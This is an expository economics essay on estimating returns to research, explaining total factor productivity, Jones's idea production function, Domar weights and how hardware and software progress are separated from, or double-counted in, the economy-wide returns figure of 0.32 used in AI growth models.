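# Returns to research in software, hardware and the whole economy: how they are separated and where they are counted twice

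## What are returns to research?

Returns to research are the amount of technological progress that a given growth in research effort produces. Economists express them as a single number, r, which is the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when the effort that goes into improving it rises by one percent. Forecasts of what happens once AI systems do research themselves depend heavily on r, because it helps determine whether progress then speeds up or peters out. Growth models of AI, such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), need one value of r for software, another for computing hardware and another for the rest of the economy. Modellers take the value for the rest of the economy from productivity statistics for the whole economy, which includes chips and software. That value therefore already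 includes progress in those two fields and the research behind it, even though it is supposed to describe everything else.

### Total factor productivity

An economy can produce more because it uses more labour and capital, or because it gets more out of the labour and capital it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital, and its growth captures only the latter kind of improvement. Nobody observes it directly. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow found its growth by subtraction:

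growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. The method uses them to estimate how strongly output responds to each input. If capital earns 30% of income, the method assumes that 1% more capital yields 0.3% more output. Suppose that, with the same shares, output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours of work by 1%. Capital then accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth, also known as the Solow residual.

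Because TFP growth is a residual, it includes not only new inventions but also better management, the movement of workers to firms that use them well, and errors in the statistics. These errors can be large. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the example of China, where official figures for real output imply TFP growth of about 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while a series that shows higher output in 1978 implies growth close to zero. Any such error directly affects an estimate of r, since TFP growth is the numerator.

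### The law of motion for ideas

Solow's method measures TFP growth without explaining it. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which growth comes from people who look for new ideas, and in which a constant number of researchers yields a constant growth rate. Double the researchers, and the economy grows twice as fast for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and modified the model to fit. The equation that economists now use for the purpose is

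(dA/dt)/A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology. For a whole economy it is TFP; for chips it might be computing power per dollar.
- (dA/dt)/A is the growth rate of A, for instance 0.03 a year.
- R is research effort, either a count of researchers or research spending divided by what a researcher earns.
- λ (lambda) is how far more research at one time raises the flow of new ideas. If λ is 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the researchers, because people duplicate each other's work.
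- β (beta) is how fast further progress gets harder as the technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve; if β is 3, each doubling cuts it to an eighth. Romer's model is the special case where β is 0 and λ is 1.
- θ (theta) is a constant for how easy the field is overall. It also absorbs the choice of units, and it drops out of what follows.

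### From two exponents to one number

The returns to research are the ratio r = λ/β. If we assume a balanced growth path, in which the technology grows at a constant rate g_A and the research effort at a constant rate g_R, we can calculate r from these two rates without knowing either exponent.

1. On such a path the growth rate of A does not change, so the left side of the law of motion is constant.
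2. The right side must then be constant too, which means that R^λ · A^(−β) does not change over time.
3. Take logarithms: λ · log R − β · log A is constant.
4. Differentiate with respect to time. The logarithm of a quantity that grows at rate g rises by g each year, so λ · g_R − β · g_A = 0.
5. Rearrange: g_A = (λ/β) · g_R, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_R.

In Jones's model, progress makes further progress harder, and a growing research force cancels out the added difficulty. If the research force stops growing, technology still advances, but more and more slowly. The long-run growth rate therefore depends on the growth of the population from which researchers come.

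Suppose research effort in a field grows by 6% a year and its technology by 3%, so r = 3/6 = 0.5. After about 23 years, the technology has doubled and research effort has quadrupled. If λ is 1 and β is 2, the increase in effort multiplies the technology's growth rate by 4 and the doubling of technology divides it by 4, so it stays at 3%. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the same changes multiply the growth rate by 2 and divide it by 2, so it also stays at 3%. We therefore can't tell these cases apart from the two growth rates alone.

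Technologies with the same r but different β improve at different rates once research effort stops growing. If research effort is frozen at its starting level, the technology takes 50 years to double with β at 2 and about 33 years with β at 1. So r determines where a technology ends up relative to its research effort, while the separate exponents also affect how quickly it gets there.

The separate exponents are very hard to estimate, for the reason given in the example. Erdil and colleagues calculate that in the standard US data, TFP and the number of researchers rise together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of observations hold about as much information on λ and β individually as three independent observations would. Many studies set λ to 1 and report β. This does not distort r if the growth rates are steady, but the resulting β is not a measurement of how much harder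 ideas have become.

### When the ratio of growth rates misleads

A technology off its balanced path can grow much faster or slower than r times the growth of its research effort. In a young field, for example, the technology may be far below the level that its current researchers could sustain, and it will grow quickly while it catches up. Dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research effort then overestimates r.

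Erdil and colleagues found a case of this in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured technology by software efficiency, meaning how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one, and research effort by the number of test runs the project completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. When they instead fitted a version of the law of motion with random shocks to the whole series, they estimated r at about 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15. With that r, efficiency on a balanced path would have grown by only about 19% a year. The threefold error is serious because it moves the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

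The choice of what to measure can distort r just as much. Research input could include only the people who work on leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrower count usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in the denominator means a lower r. The scale used for output also matters. For example, an engineer can count the transistors in a square millimetre of a chip or along a one-millimetre line. The count per area is the square of the count per line, so it grows twice as fast, and r is twice as high for the same chips and the same researchers. Two values of r are comparable only if the technologies are measured in comparable units.

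### Why the value 1 matters

Suppose now that a technology does its own research. The obvious candidate is AI software. Imagine that AI systems carry out all the research on making AI software more efficient, and that they run on a fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips deliver twice as much AI work, and research effort doubles with it. R is then proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes

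(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Whether the growth rate rises or falls depends on the sign of λ − β, or equivalently on whether r is above or below 1. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement, and the growth rate rises. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each improvement adds more to difficulty than to effort, so the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how long successive doublings take if β is 1 and the first one takes 12 months.

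| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. No real technology becomes infinite, so the result means that growth speeds up until something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, stops the acceleration.

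The threshold of 1 applies only if A is measured in units where doubling it helps research as much as doubling the workforce, and only if nothing else holds the research back. Erdil and colleagues note that past software progress may have depended on growth in computing power for experiments as well as in the number of people. If so, better software on a fixed stock of chips would not double research effort, and an r somewhat above 1 would not be enough.

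Other inputs can also lower the returns to research needed for explosive growth, if they grow along with the technology. One example is an economy in which machines do all the work, including research, and people reinvest part of output in more machines. Its output is A · K^α, where K is the stock of machines and α (alpha) is the percentage rise in output from 1% more of them. Steady growth requires machines to grow as fast as output, so g_K = g_A + α · g_K, or g_A = (1 − α) · g_K. Since the machines are the researchers, the law of motion also requires g_A = r · g_K. Both can hold only if r = 1 − α. If r is any larger, growth accelerates without limit, so the condition for an explosion is r + α > 1.

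This is why arguments for explosive growth can use a return far below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a value of about 0.32 for the US economy and conclude that α need only exceed 0.68. They consider this a modest requirement because a second set of identical factories with identical machine workers should double output, which would put α at 1. (They write φ for the exponent here called β, and β for the one here called α.) In the model by Davidson and colleagues, research in one sector also raises the productivity of research in the others, and the condition for explosive growth combines the returns in all sectors.

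### Rates of return and research productivity

Two other quantities have similar names, and people often confuse them with r.

The rate of return on research spending is a financial measure: what a dollar of research earns each year. It depends on how much the technology is worth, whereas r is a percentage per percentage and contains no dollars. Imagine an economy that produces $20 trillion a year and spends $500 billion of that on research, with an r of 0.5. Raising research by 1% costs $5 billion a year and eventually lifts output by 0.5%, or $100 billion, which is $20 for every dollar. Now take a niche industry with $10 billion in sales, $1 billion of research and an r of 1. There, 1% more research costs $10 million a year and eventually brings in about $100 million, or $10 for every dollar. The niche has twice the r and half the payoff. (A proper rate of return would also discount the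 gains for the years they take to arrive.)

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It is the main subject of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), whose best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by almost 7% a year, faster than the paper's estimate of roughly 5% for the economy as a whole.

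Chip research has especially good returns, despite the steep fall in its growth per researcher. If a technology grows at a steady rate, growth per researcher must fall exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, whatever λ and β are, so a steep fall shows that a field has been hiring quickly. Estimating r requires comparing the hiring with the resulting progress, and chip density grew by about 35% a year. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues divide the 7% growth in researchers by the 35% growth in density and get a β of 0.2 for chips, which corresponds to an r of 5. Economy-wide TFP grew by only about 1.5% a year, and the same method gives a β above 3, or an r of roughly 0.3. Chips had the weakest diminishing returns of any case for which they estimated a positive β. They attribute the hiring to demand, because so many industries want better chips that the extra researchers were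 worth paying for, even as each one contributed less to the growth rate.

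## How does growth accounting split progress into hardware, software and a residual?

Some of the economy's TFP growth comes from better chips and software. To find out how much, we need a rule for adding up productivity growth across industries, and then a way to split the total between chips, software and everything else.

### Adding up industries

Firms sell much of what they make to other firms. An industry's gross output is roughly its total sales, and its intermediate inputs are the things it buys from other firms and uses up, such as parts and electricity. GDP counts only sales to final buyers, which include firms that invest in new equipment. In 1961 Evsey Domar proposed a rule for getting from industry productivity to the aggregate, and Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved it:

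aggregate TFP growth = sum over all industries of (gross output ÷ GDP) × TFP growth

Economists call the ratios Domar weights and the result Hulten's theorem.

Suppose chip makers use only labour and sell $5 billion of chips a year, all to other firms as parts. The rest of the economy combines these chips with $95 billion of labour and sells $100 billion of goods to final buyers. GDP is $100 billion, so the Domar weights are 0.05 for chips and 1.00 for the rest.

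If TFP grows by 20% a year in chips and by 1% in the other industry, aggregate TFP grows by 0.05 × 20 + 1.00 × 1 = 2%. We can check this without the theorem. With the same workers, chip makers make 20% more chips. Chips make up 5% of the other industry's costs, so 20% more chips raise its output by 1%, and its own TFP growth adds another 1%. The chip industry has 5% of GDP but produces half of the economy's TFP growth, which is its contribution share. An industry's contribution share can be far larger than its share of GDP if its TFP grows fast enough.

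The weights in the example add up to 1.05. If both industries improve by 1%, final output rises by 1.05%, because the second industry becomes 1% more productive and also gets 1% more chips. In a real economy, with many layers of suppliers, the sum is much further above one.

In his proof, Hulten defines each industry's TFP growth as the growth of its gross output minus the weighted growth of all its inputs, including intermediate ones. He then adds up the industries. Every delivery from one firm to another appears once as the seller's output and once as the buyer's input, so these deliveries cancel out, leaving the growth of final output minus the growth of labour and capital. The proof assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns what it adds to output, and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output.

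Hulten also distinguishes productivity change that originates in a sector from the impact of productivity change on that sector. In the example, one of the two percentage points originates in chips, but both appear in final goods because no final buyer buys a chip. Counting either by origin or by impact gives a total of 2%, but adding the chip makers' point to the full gain in final goods would count that point twice.

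Some published figures measure an industry's productivity relative to value added, which is its gross output minus its intermediate inputs. The matching weight for these figures is the industry's share of GDP. Suppose an industry has sales of $10 billion and value added of $5 billion in a $100 billion economy. If it makes 8% more with the same inputs, its gross-output TFP grows by 8%, but the extra $0.8 billion is 16% of its value added. Multiplying the 8% by the Domar weight of 0.10 gives a contribution of 0.8 points, and so does multiplying the 16% by the GDP share of 0.05. Multiplying the 16% by the Domar weight would give 1.6 points, which is twice the correct contribution. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports value-added TFP growth of 12.8% a year for US makers of computers and electronics from 1987 to 2017.

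Domar weights are also reliable only for small changes, because they shift as an industry improves. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and with a fixed weight of 0.02, infinite progress in software would make GDP infinite. Jones and Tonetti calculate instead that infinite productivity in every task software now performs would raise GDP by only about 2%. They assume software is a poor substitute for the other things firms need (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), so its share of GDP shrinks towards zero as it gets cheaper.

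### Reading hardware progress from prices

To use the rule for computing hardware, we need the industry's TFP growth, which economists often infer from quality-adjusted prices, meaning the price of a given amount of performance. If this year's $1,000 computer does twice the work of last year's, the quality-adjusted price of computers has halved. Hardware quality, the computing power that a unit of real spending buys, is the inverse of this price after adjusting for general inflation.

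*ICT Prices and ICT Services* (Byrne and Corrado, 2017) links prices to productivity in a two-sector model, in which one sector makes information and communication technology (ICT) and the other makes everything else.

1. Both sectors use the same mix of inputs and pay the same wages. They differ only in how much they get out of those inputs.
2. A bundle of inputs that costs $100 therefore makes A_T units of ICT or A_N units of other goods.
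3. Competition keeps prices equal to costs, so a unit of ICT costs 100/A_T and a unit of other goods costs 100/A_N.
4. The price of ICT relative to other goods is A_N/A_T. It falls each year by the difference between the two sectors' TFP growth rates.

If computers get 15% cheaper each year relative to other goods, and TFP in the rest of the economy grows by 1%, then TFP in making computers grows by about 16%.

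Each assumption can fail. If a chip maker faces little competition and keeps part of a cost saving as profit, its price falls by less than its cost, and the method underestimates its progress. This error comes from the rise in the profit margin, so a constant margin doesn't cause it. Computers also get cheaper partly because their chips do, so estimating computer makers' productivity from computer prices alone counts the chip makers' progress as well.

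Official ICT prices may also be wrong. Byrne and Corrado build new quality-adjusted price indexes for products such as networking equipment, high-end computers and storage, and find that official statistics substantially understate how fast ICT prices have fallen.

### One improvement, two places

Suppose a computer maker doubles the performance of its machines without using more labour, capital or parts. Statisticians record that the quality-adjusted price has halved and real output has doubled. Inputs have not changed, so the whole gain is TFP growth in the computer industry. Economists call this the production effect.

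An insurance company now gets twice the computing power for the same spending and can process more claims. Its measured capital has grown, so growth accounting attributes the extra output to capital and records no TFP growth at the insurer. This is the use effect, a case of capital deepening, which means more capital per hour of work.

The same technical advance has raised output in two places: more computers are produced, and more insurance is produced with them. These are separate gains, so the accounts are consistent, but only the first, the production effect, remains in aggregate TFP. Solow's method has already subtracted the second, the use effect, along with the rest of capital's contribution. To remove hardware progress from economy-wide TFP growth, we therefore subtract only the production effect.

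Computers differ from the chips in the earlier example, which were intermediate inputs. Intermediate inputs cancel out when we add up industries, so the gain to the chips' buyers stayed in aggregate TFP. A computer that lasts several years is a capital good, which counts as final output in the year someone buys it and as an input in later years.

Byrne and Corrado give a formula for what the ICT sector adds to the growth of output per hour in the long run:

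contribution = p × (k + s)/l + p × w

- p is how fast ICT gets cheaper relative to other goods.
- k is the share of national income that ICT capital earns.
- s is what other firms spend on ICT services, such as cloud computing, relative to national income.
- l is labour's share of income.
- w is the ICT sector's share of final output.

The first term is the use effect and the second is the production effect. Dividing by labour's share allows for a feedback, since higher output leads to more investment in capital of every kind, which raises output again. With invented but plausible values (p = 10% a year, k = 0.05, s = 0.01, l = 0.6 and w = 0.05), the use effect is 1.0 percentage point a year and the production effect is 0.5. Byrne and Corrado's calibration for the US puts the total at up to 1.4 points. These totals are not contributions to TFP, because most of the use effect is capital deepening.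 The rest comes from services that firms buy from the ICT sector, which are intermediate inputs, so any TFP growth in supplying them does add to aggregate TFP growth.

The size of the use effect depends on the share of income that ICT capital earns, and cheaper computing does not necessarily raise that share. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of US business income rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. It fell despite enormous growth in computing power because prices fell faster than use increased.

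Errors in hardware prices can cause hardware progress to be counted as general progress. Suppose quality-adjusted computer prices fall 10 percentage points a year faster than the official index shows, and that computers make up 3% of GDP and earn 3% of income. Measured GDP growth is then 0.3 percentage points too low, because the statistics miss some of the growth in computer output. The measured contribution of capital is also about 0.3 points too low, once the stock of computers has had time to reflect the error. Aggregate TFP growth is therefore about right, but too little of it is attributed to computer makers and too much to the firms that use computers.

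If a country imports all its computers, missing an improvement in their quality also distorts aggregate TFP. The error understates investment and imports by the same amount, so GDP is unaffected, but it still understates capital growth, and the contribution of the missing capital is counted as domestic TFP growth. With correct prices, the importing country gets only the use effect, and the TFP growth from making computers is counted in the country that produces them.

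### Investment-specific technical change

Growth accounting counts the insurer's new computers as capital, even though the company could afford so many only because technology had made them cheap. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) instead attributes to technology the growth that comes from better capital goods.

They separate two kinds of progress. Neutral progress lets the economy make more of everything from the same capital and labour. Investment-specific progress only improves new capital goods. A common way to write the latter is

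capital next year = (1 − δ) × capital this year + q × investment

Here δ (delta) is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and q is the amount of productive capital that one unit of forgone consumption buys. If q doubles, the same saving buys twice as much equipment. Economists infer q from the falling quality-adjusted price of equipment relative to consumer goods. A higher q doesn't make existing machines more productive, so firms have to invest to benefit.

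Greenwood and colleagues calibrate a model of this kind to the US national accounts and conclude that investment-specific change accounts for most of postwar growth. Their category includes improvements in many kinds of capital goods, not only computers. They also credit those improvements with the growth from the extra capital that people accumulate as a result, and standard TFP excludes that contribution. Their result therefore doesn't imply that hardware accounts for most of measured TFP growth.

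Hulten reports an earlier calculation, for technical progress in general, that shows how much this choice matters. From 1948 to 1966 the standard residual grew by 1.42% a year and accounted for 34% of US output growth. Adding the capital accumulation that productivity growth had induced raised the figure to 2.67% a year, or nearly 64% of growth. Both calculations use the same data, but the second attributes some of the growth to technology instead of capital. A contribution share for hardware therefore can't be interpreted unless we know which convention it follows. Estimates of r that start from TFP data use the narrower convention, the standard residual.

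### Two meanings of software

Software is an asset in the national accounts. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis lists it under intellectual property products, alongside research and artistic originals such as films. When a bank pays $10 million for a payments system, statisticians add $10 million to investment, count the system as part of the bank's capital and write it down as it ages. Economists therefore subtract its contribution, like that of any other capital, when they calculate TFP.

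In models of AI progress, "software" usually means software efficiency, the useful AI work that a unit of computing power yields. Better algorithms raise it. No official account measures it, and it can change independently of software investment. If a bank buys 1,000 more licences for an old program, software investment rises but no algorithm improves. A researcher who finds a way to train a model with half the computation raises software efficiency even if nobody buys anything.

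The software industry's productivity is a poor measure of software progress. Jones and Tonetti report TFP growth of 1.8% a year for "software" from 1987 to 2017, but the figure covers the publishing industry, which includes software companies. It measures growth in the industry's real sales per unit of labour and capital, and its accuracy depends on price indexes for products that change constantly.

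### Where a better AI algorithm would appear

Suppose an AI company finds a way to halve the computation its model needs for each answer. The gain could appear in several places in the statistics, depending on what the company does next.

| What the company does | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|
| Keeps its price and rents half as many chips | TFP of the AI company |
| Halves its price, and the price index reflects this | TFP of the AI company; business customers record more intermediate inputs |
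| Gives better answers at the old price, and the index misses the improvement | TFP of business customers; nowhere, if the customers are households |
| Puts the method into software that firms buy as an asset, and the index reflects the improvement | TFP of the AI company, then capital deepening at the buyers |
| Publishes the method for free | TFP of whoever uses it |
| Uses the spare chips for its own research | Nowhere at first |

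The last row follows from the fact that statisticians value in-house research at cost, because it has no market price. If a laboratory learns twice as much for the same spending, its measured research output stays the same. The gain appears in the statistics only if the results later improve something the company sells.

Software efficiency and TFP also have different units. In the first row, if rented chips make up half of the company's costs, halving the number of chips cuts its total inputs by a quarter. Software efficiency doubles, but the company's TFP rises by only a third, because it produces the same output from 75% of the inputs. To find the effect on aggregate TFP, we would multiply this one-third rise by the company's Domar weight. An estimate of r for software efficiency therefore isn't in the same units as an estimate of r for economy-wide TFP, even before we remove any overlap.

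The closest thing to algorithmic efficiency in the conventional literature is probably Byrne and Corrado's treatment of data centres. If a firm pays a consultant to virtualise its servers, so that one can do work that used to occupy several, they model the service as an increase in the efficiency of the ICT equipment the firm already owns. They also work out that when a cloud provider keeps its servers busier, the price of cloud services falls faster than the price of the equipment, and the gap reflects the better use of the equipment. Similarly, an algorithm that needs fewer chips per answer would open a gap between the price of answers and the price of chips. Researchers could estimate software efficiency from that gap after adjusting for the quality of the answers and for changes in profit margins.

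### Improving machines, automation and other productivity

Domar's rule splits TFP growth according to the industry where it originates, while Jones and Tonetti split it according to the factor that improved. In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential, and either people or machines can do each one. TFP can grow because machines improve at their tasks, because people improve at theirs, or for other reasons, such as better products.

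Automation, the switch from people to machines in a given task, turns out to add nothing at the moment it happens. Say a task costs $10 an hour with a worker, and the machine that could do it used to cost more but now also costs $10. The firm switches and saves nothing. It gains afterwards, if the machine's cost per task keeps falling while the worker's does not. Jones and Tonetti therefore write

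TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where baseline growth is the improvement of people plus the other sources.

Putting numbers on this requires the share of tasks that machines perform, which they obtained by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. In the US private business sector, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, labour becomes more productive even if nobody gets better at any task. In the model, this effect alone adds about 2.4% a year (1.7% divided by one minus an elasticity of substitution of 0.3). Labour-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3% a year in total, which leaves at most −0.1% for baseline growth. This is an upper limit because they assume that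 newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task.

The table gives the resulting split in percentage points a year.

| Sector | TFP growth | From machines improving faster than people (at least) | Baseline growth (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
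| Publishing, including software, 1987–2017 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

So in the economy as a whole, improving machines account for all the measured TFP growth. Automation keeps their contribution large. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the tasks they already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have added almost nothing to growth. On this calculation, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

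These results depend heavily on the language model's judgements. If tasks were automated at half the measured rate, the lower limit on machines' yearly advantage over people would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and baseline growth could explain nearly all of TFP growth. The results also depend on the elasticity, as a value of 0.1 would reduce the loss from freezing automation to 57%. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

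Even if the numbers are right, the machine term does not isolate the contribution of computing hardware, because it also includes machines such as combine harvesters and welding robots. It covers the machines an industry uses, while improvements in the products an industry makes count as baseline growth, which may be why the computer industry has so much of it. Jones and Tonetti classify a better computer as an improvement in machines, but the official data they use already count a faster computer as more capital. To the extent that official prices reflect the added speed, the data exclude it from TFP before their calculation begins.

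### Hardware as muscle, software as instructions

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) uses the same two words for much broader categories. Its "hardware" is everything that performs physical action, including human muscles, buildings, vehicles, machines and computer chips. Its "software" is everything that supplies instructions, whether from a program or a human brain. The paper treats these two as the fundamental inputs to production, because actions and instructions are useless without each other.

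To measure them in US data for 1968 to 2019, they use a government database on the content of jobs to split each occupation's hours into manual and cognitive work. They split capital by counting structures as hardware, intellectual property products as software, and equipment as a mix of the two, depending on how manual the jobs of the people who use it are. They also assume that technical progress makes all software, human and digital, 1.5% more effective each year.

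The table shows how many percentage points each input contributed to average GDP growth of 2.71% a year. The last column accounts for changes in the content of each job over time, using data from West Germany.

| Input | Main estimate | With changing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Digital software | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Physical capital | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Human physical labour | 0.17 | −0.11 |
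| Residual | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The residual is tiny because the two software inputs already include technical progress, and because Growiec and colleagues chose their model's parameters to match average GDP growth. Software's share of output in the main calibration is 0.56, so the assumed technical progress of 1.5% a year supplies about 0.8 of the 2.71 percentage points of growth. In the calibration with changing jobs, the rate of technical progress that fits the data falls to 0.7% a year, so much of this "technology" depends on how they classify work.

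Growiec and colleagues' estimate for digital software, 0.75 points or 28% of growth, measures something different from the contribution of software in either of the two earlier senses. Their definition includes research, films and part of every kind of equipment, so digital software made up about 48% of US capital in 2019. The 0.75 points are also a contribution to GDP growth, most of which is not TFP growth. A faster chip adds to physical capital in this scheme. The theory has a variable for how well algorithms perform their tasks, but Growiec and colleagues have no data on it, so a better algorithm affects their estimates only if it changes recorded investment or is part of the 1.5% they assume.

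## Where does the economy-wide figure of 0.32 come from?

The aggregate return of 0.32 is 1 divided by 3.1, the β that Bloom and colleagues published for the US economy in 2020. They estimated β by comparing TFP growth since the 1930s with the growth of research effort over the same period, with λ set to 1. Their 2017 working paper has a β of 3.4, which gives a return of 0.29.

### The output series

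Bloom and colleagues measure the output of research by TFP growth in US private business, averaged over each decade except the last period, which runs from 2000 to 2014. They use estimates by the economist Robert Gordon for the 1930s and 1940s, and the official series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from 1950 onward.

In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom, Jones and colleagues explain that they make one change to the official BLS series for TFP growth. They add back the contribution of intellectual property products (research, software and artistic originals), which the BLS subtracts along with that of other capital. Because of that subtraction, official TFP growth leaves out part of what research contributed. If the BLS reported TFP growth of 1.0% and intellectual property contributed 0.3 percentage points, their series would show 1.3%.

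### The input series

To measure research effort, they start from investment in the same intellectual property products, most of which is research and development. They divide this spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, which the 2017 version measures as the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They adjust for pay because a laboratory whose budget and salaries both double can't employ more people. If firms spend $100 billion in a year when a graduate earns $100,000, the "effective number of researchers" is one million, even though some of the money went on equipment.

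### Chips and software in both series

The input series includes all software investment, so a bank that pays for a payments system adds to measured research effort even if nobody discovered anything while building it. This may not distort the growth of effort much, because Bloom and colleagues find that the series moves very similarly to a count of US researchers. That count presumably includes people who research chips and software, so it doesn't separate the AI sectors from the rest either.

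The output series includes the TFP growth of chip makers, computer makers and software companies, because they are all private businesses. When an insurer buys a better program, the extra output is a use effect, which the BLS subtracts as a contribution of capital. Bloom and colleagues add it back because software counts as intellectual property. They don't do the same for computers, which the accounts class as equipment. The output series therefore contains the production effect of hardware, and both the production and use effects of software investment.

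The 0.32 compares economy-wide progress with economy-wide research, and both include chips and software. Chips alone have an r of about 5 when progress is measured by transistor density. Removing chips would change both growth rates, so we can't tell from the 0.32 alone whether the figure for the rest of the economy would be higher or lower.

### From falling research productivity to β

Bloom and colleagues calculate that the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or by 4.3% a year. Over the same period, TFP growth fell by a factor of about 1.8. Research productivity, which is TFP growth per effective researcher, therefore fell 41-fold, or by 5.1% a year.

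If λ is 1, the law of motion implies that research productivity equals θ · A^(−β), so it falls by β percent whenever TFP rises by one percent. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, so β is 5/1.5, or a little over 3. Small differences in the rates change the second digit. The summary table in the 2017 version has a fall of 5.3% and a β of 3.4, whereas a β of 3.1 and a fall of 5.1% imply that TFP grew by about 1.65% a year.

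The balanced-growth formula, r = g_A/g_R, gives a higher figure of 1.5/4.3 = 0.35, or 0.38 if TFP growth is 1.65%. The two methods would agree if TFP growth had been steady. Because it slowed, research productivity fell by 0.8 percentage points a year more than research effort rose, and Bloom and colleagues' method attributes this extra fall to diminishing returns. This is correct if the law of motion holds and nothing else slowed growth, but if something else did, such as worse regulation, the method underestimates r.

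Because TFP growth slowed, r also depends on λ. On a balanced path, r is the same for any λ, but here the growth rate of TFP itself shrank by 0.8% a year, so λ × 4.3 − β × 1.65 has to equal −0.8. With λ at 1, β is 3.1 and r is 0.32. With λ at 0.5, β is 1.8 and r is 0.28. Erdil and colleagues mention a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs at one time, so a λ below 1 is plausible. But even a large error in λ changes the aggregate return by only a few hundredths.

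A more basic problem is that the data may not show any effect of research effort. Erdil and colleagues propose that an effort series should at least explain the technology's growth better than a model in which research has no effect (λ = 0). They find that often no available series passes this test. Dividing one growth rate by another still produces an r, even if the two series are unrelated.

Growth was also uneven within the period. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity fell 8-fold from the 1960s to the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold from the 1980s to the 2000s. The rates in the table follow from these figures and the 41-fold total.

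| Period | Total fall in research productivity | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 1960s | 5.1-fold | 5.4% |
| 1960s to 1980s | 4.7-fold | 7.7% |
| 1980s to 2000s | 1.7-fold | 2.4% |

The whole fall in research productivity since the 1980s came from rising effort, so effort grew by about 2.4% a year and TFP growth was as fast at the end as at the beginning. If TFP grew by between 1.2% and 1.5% a year then, r was between 0.5 and 0.6. The long-run figure of 0.32 is lower largely because research productivity fell so steeply between the 1960s and the 1980s.

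### Whose research counts?

The growth of effort depends on which wages we divide by. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so average graduate pay would rise more slowly than pay for someone of constant ability. Dividing by average pay would then make effort appear to grow too fast. As a rough correction, Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowers β to 2.5 and raises r to 0.40. When they divide by GDP per person instead of wages, β is 2.6 and r is 0.38.

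The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that a growing research sector has a similar problem. The people with the greatest advantage in research over other work tend to go into it first, so later recruits are less suited to it. Growth per researcher can therefore fall even if ideas are no harder to find. Erdil and colleagues note that dividing by wages may not correct for this, because the latest recruit may be less productive than the average researcher.

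If the average quality of researchers fell by 1% a year, effective effort grew by 3.3% a year instead of 4.3%, and r is 0.40, the same as with the wage correction. If quality fell by 2% a year, r is 0.53. According to Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that such declines are transient. Presumably they end once the share of workers in research stops rising. If so, the 0.32 understates what the economy would gain from additional researchers of constant quality.

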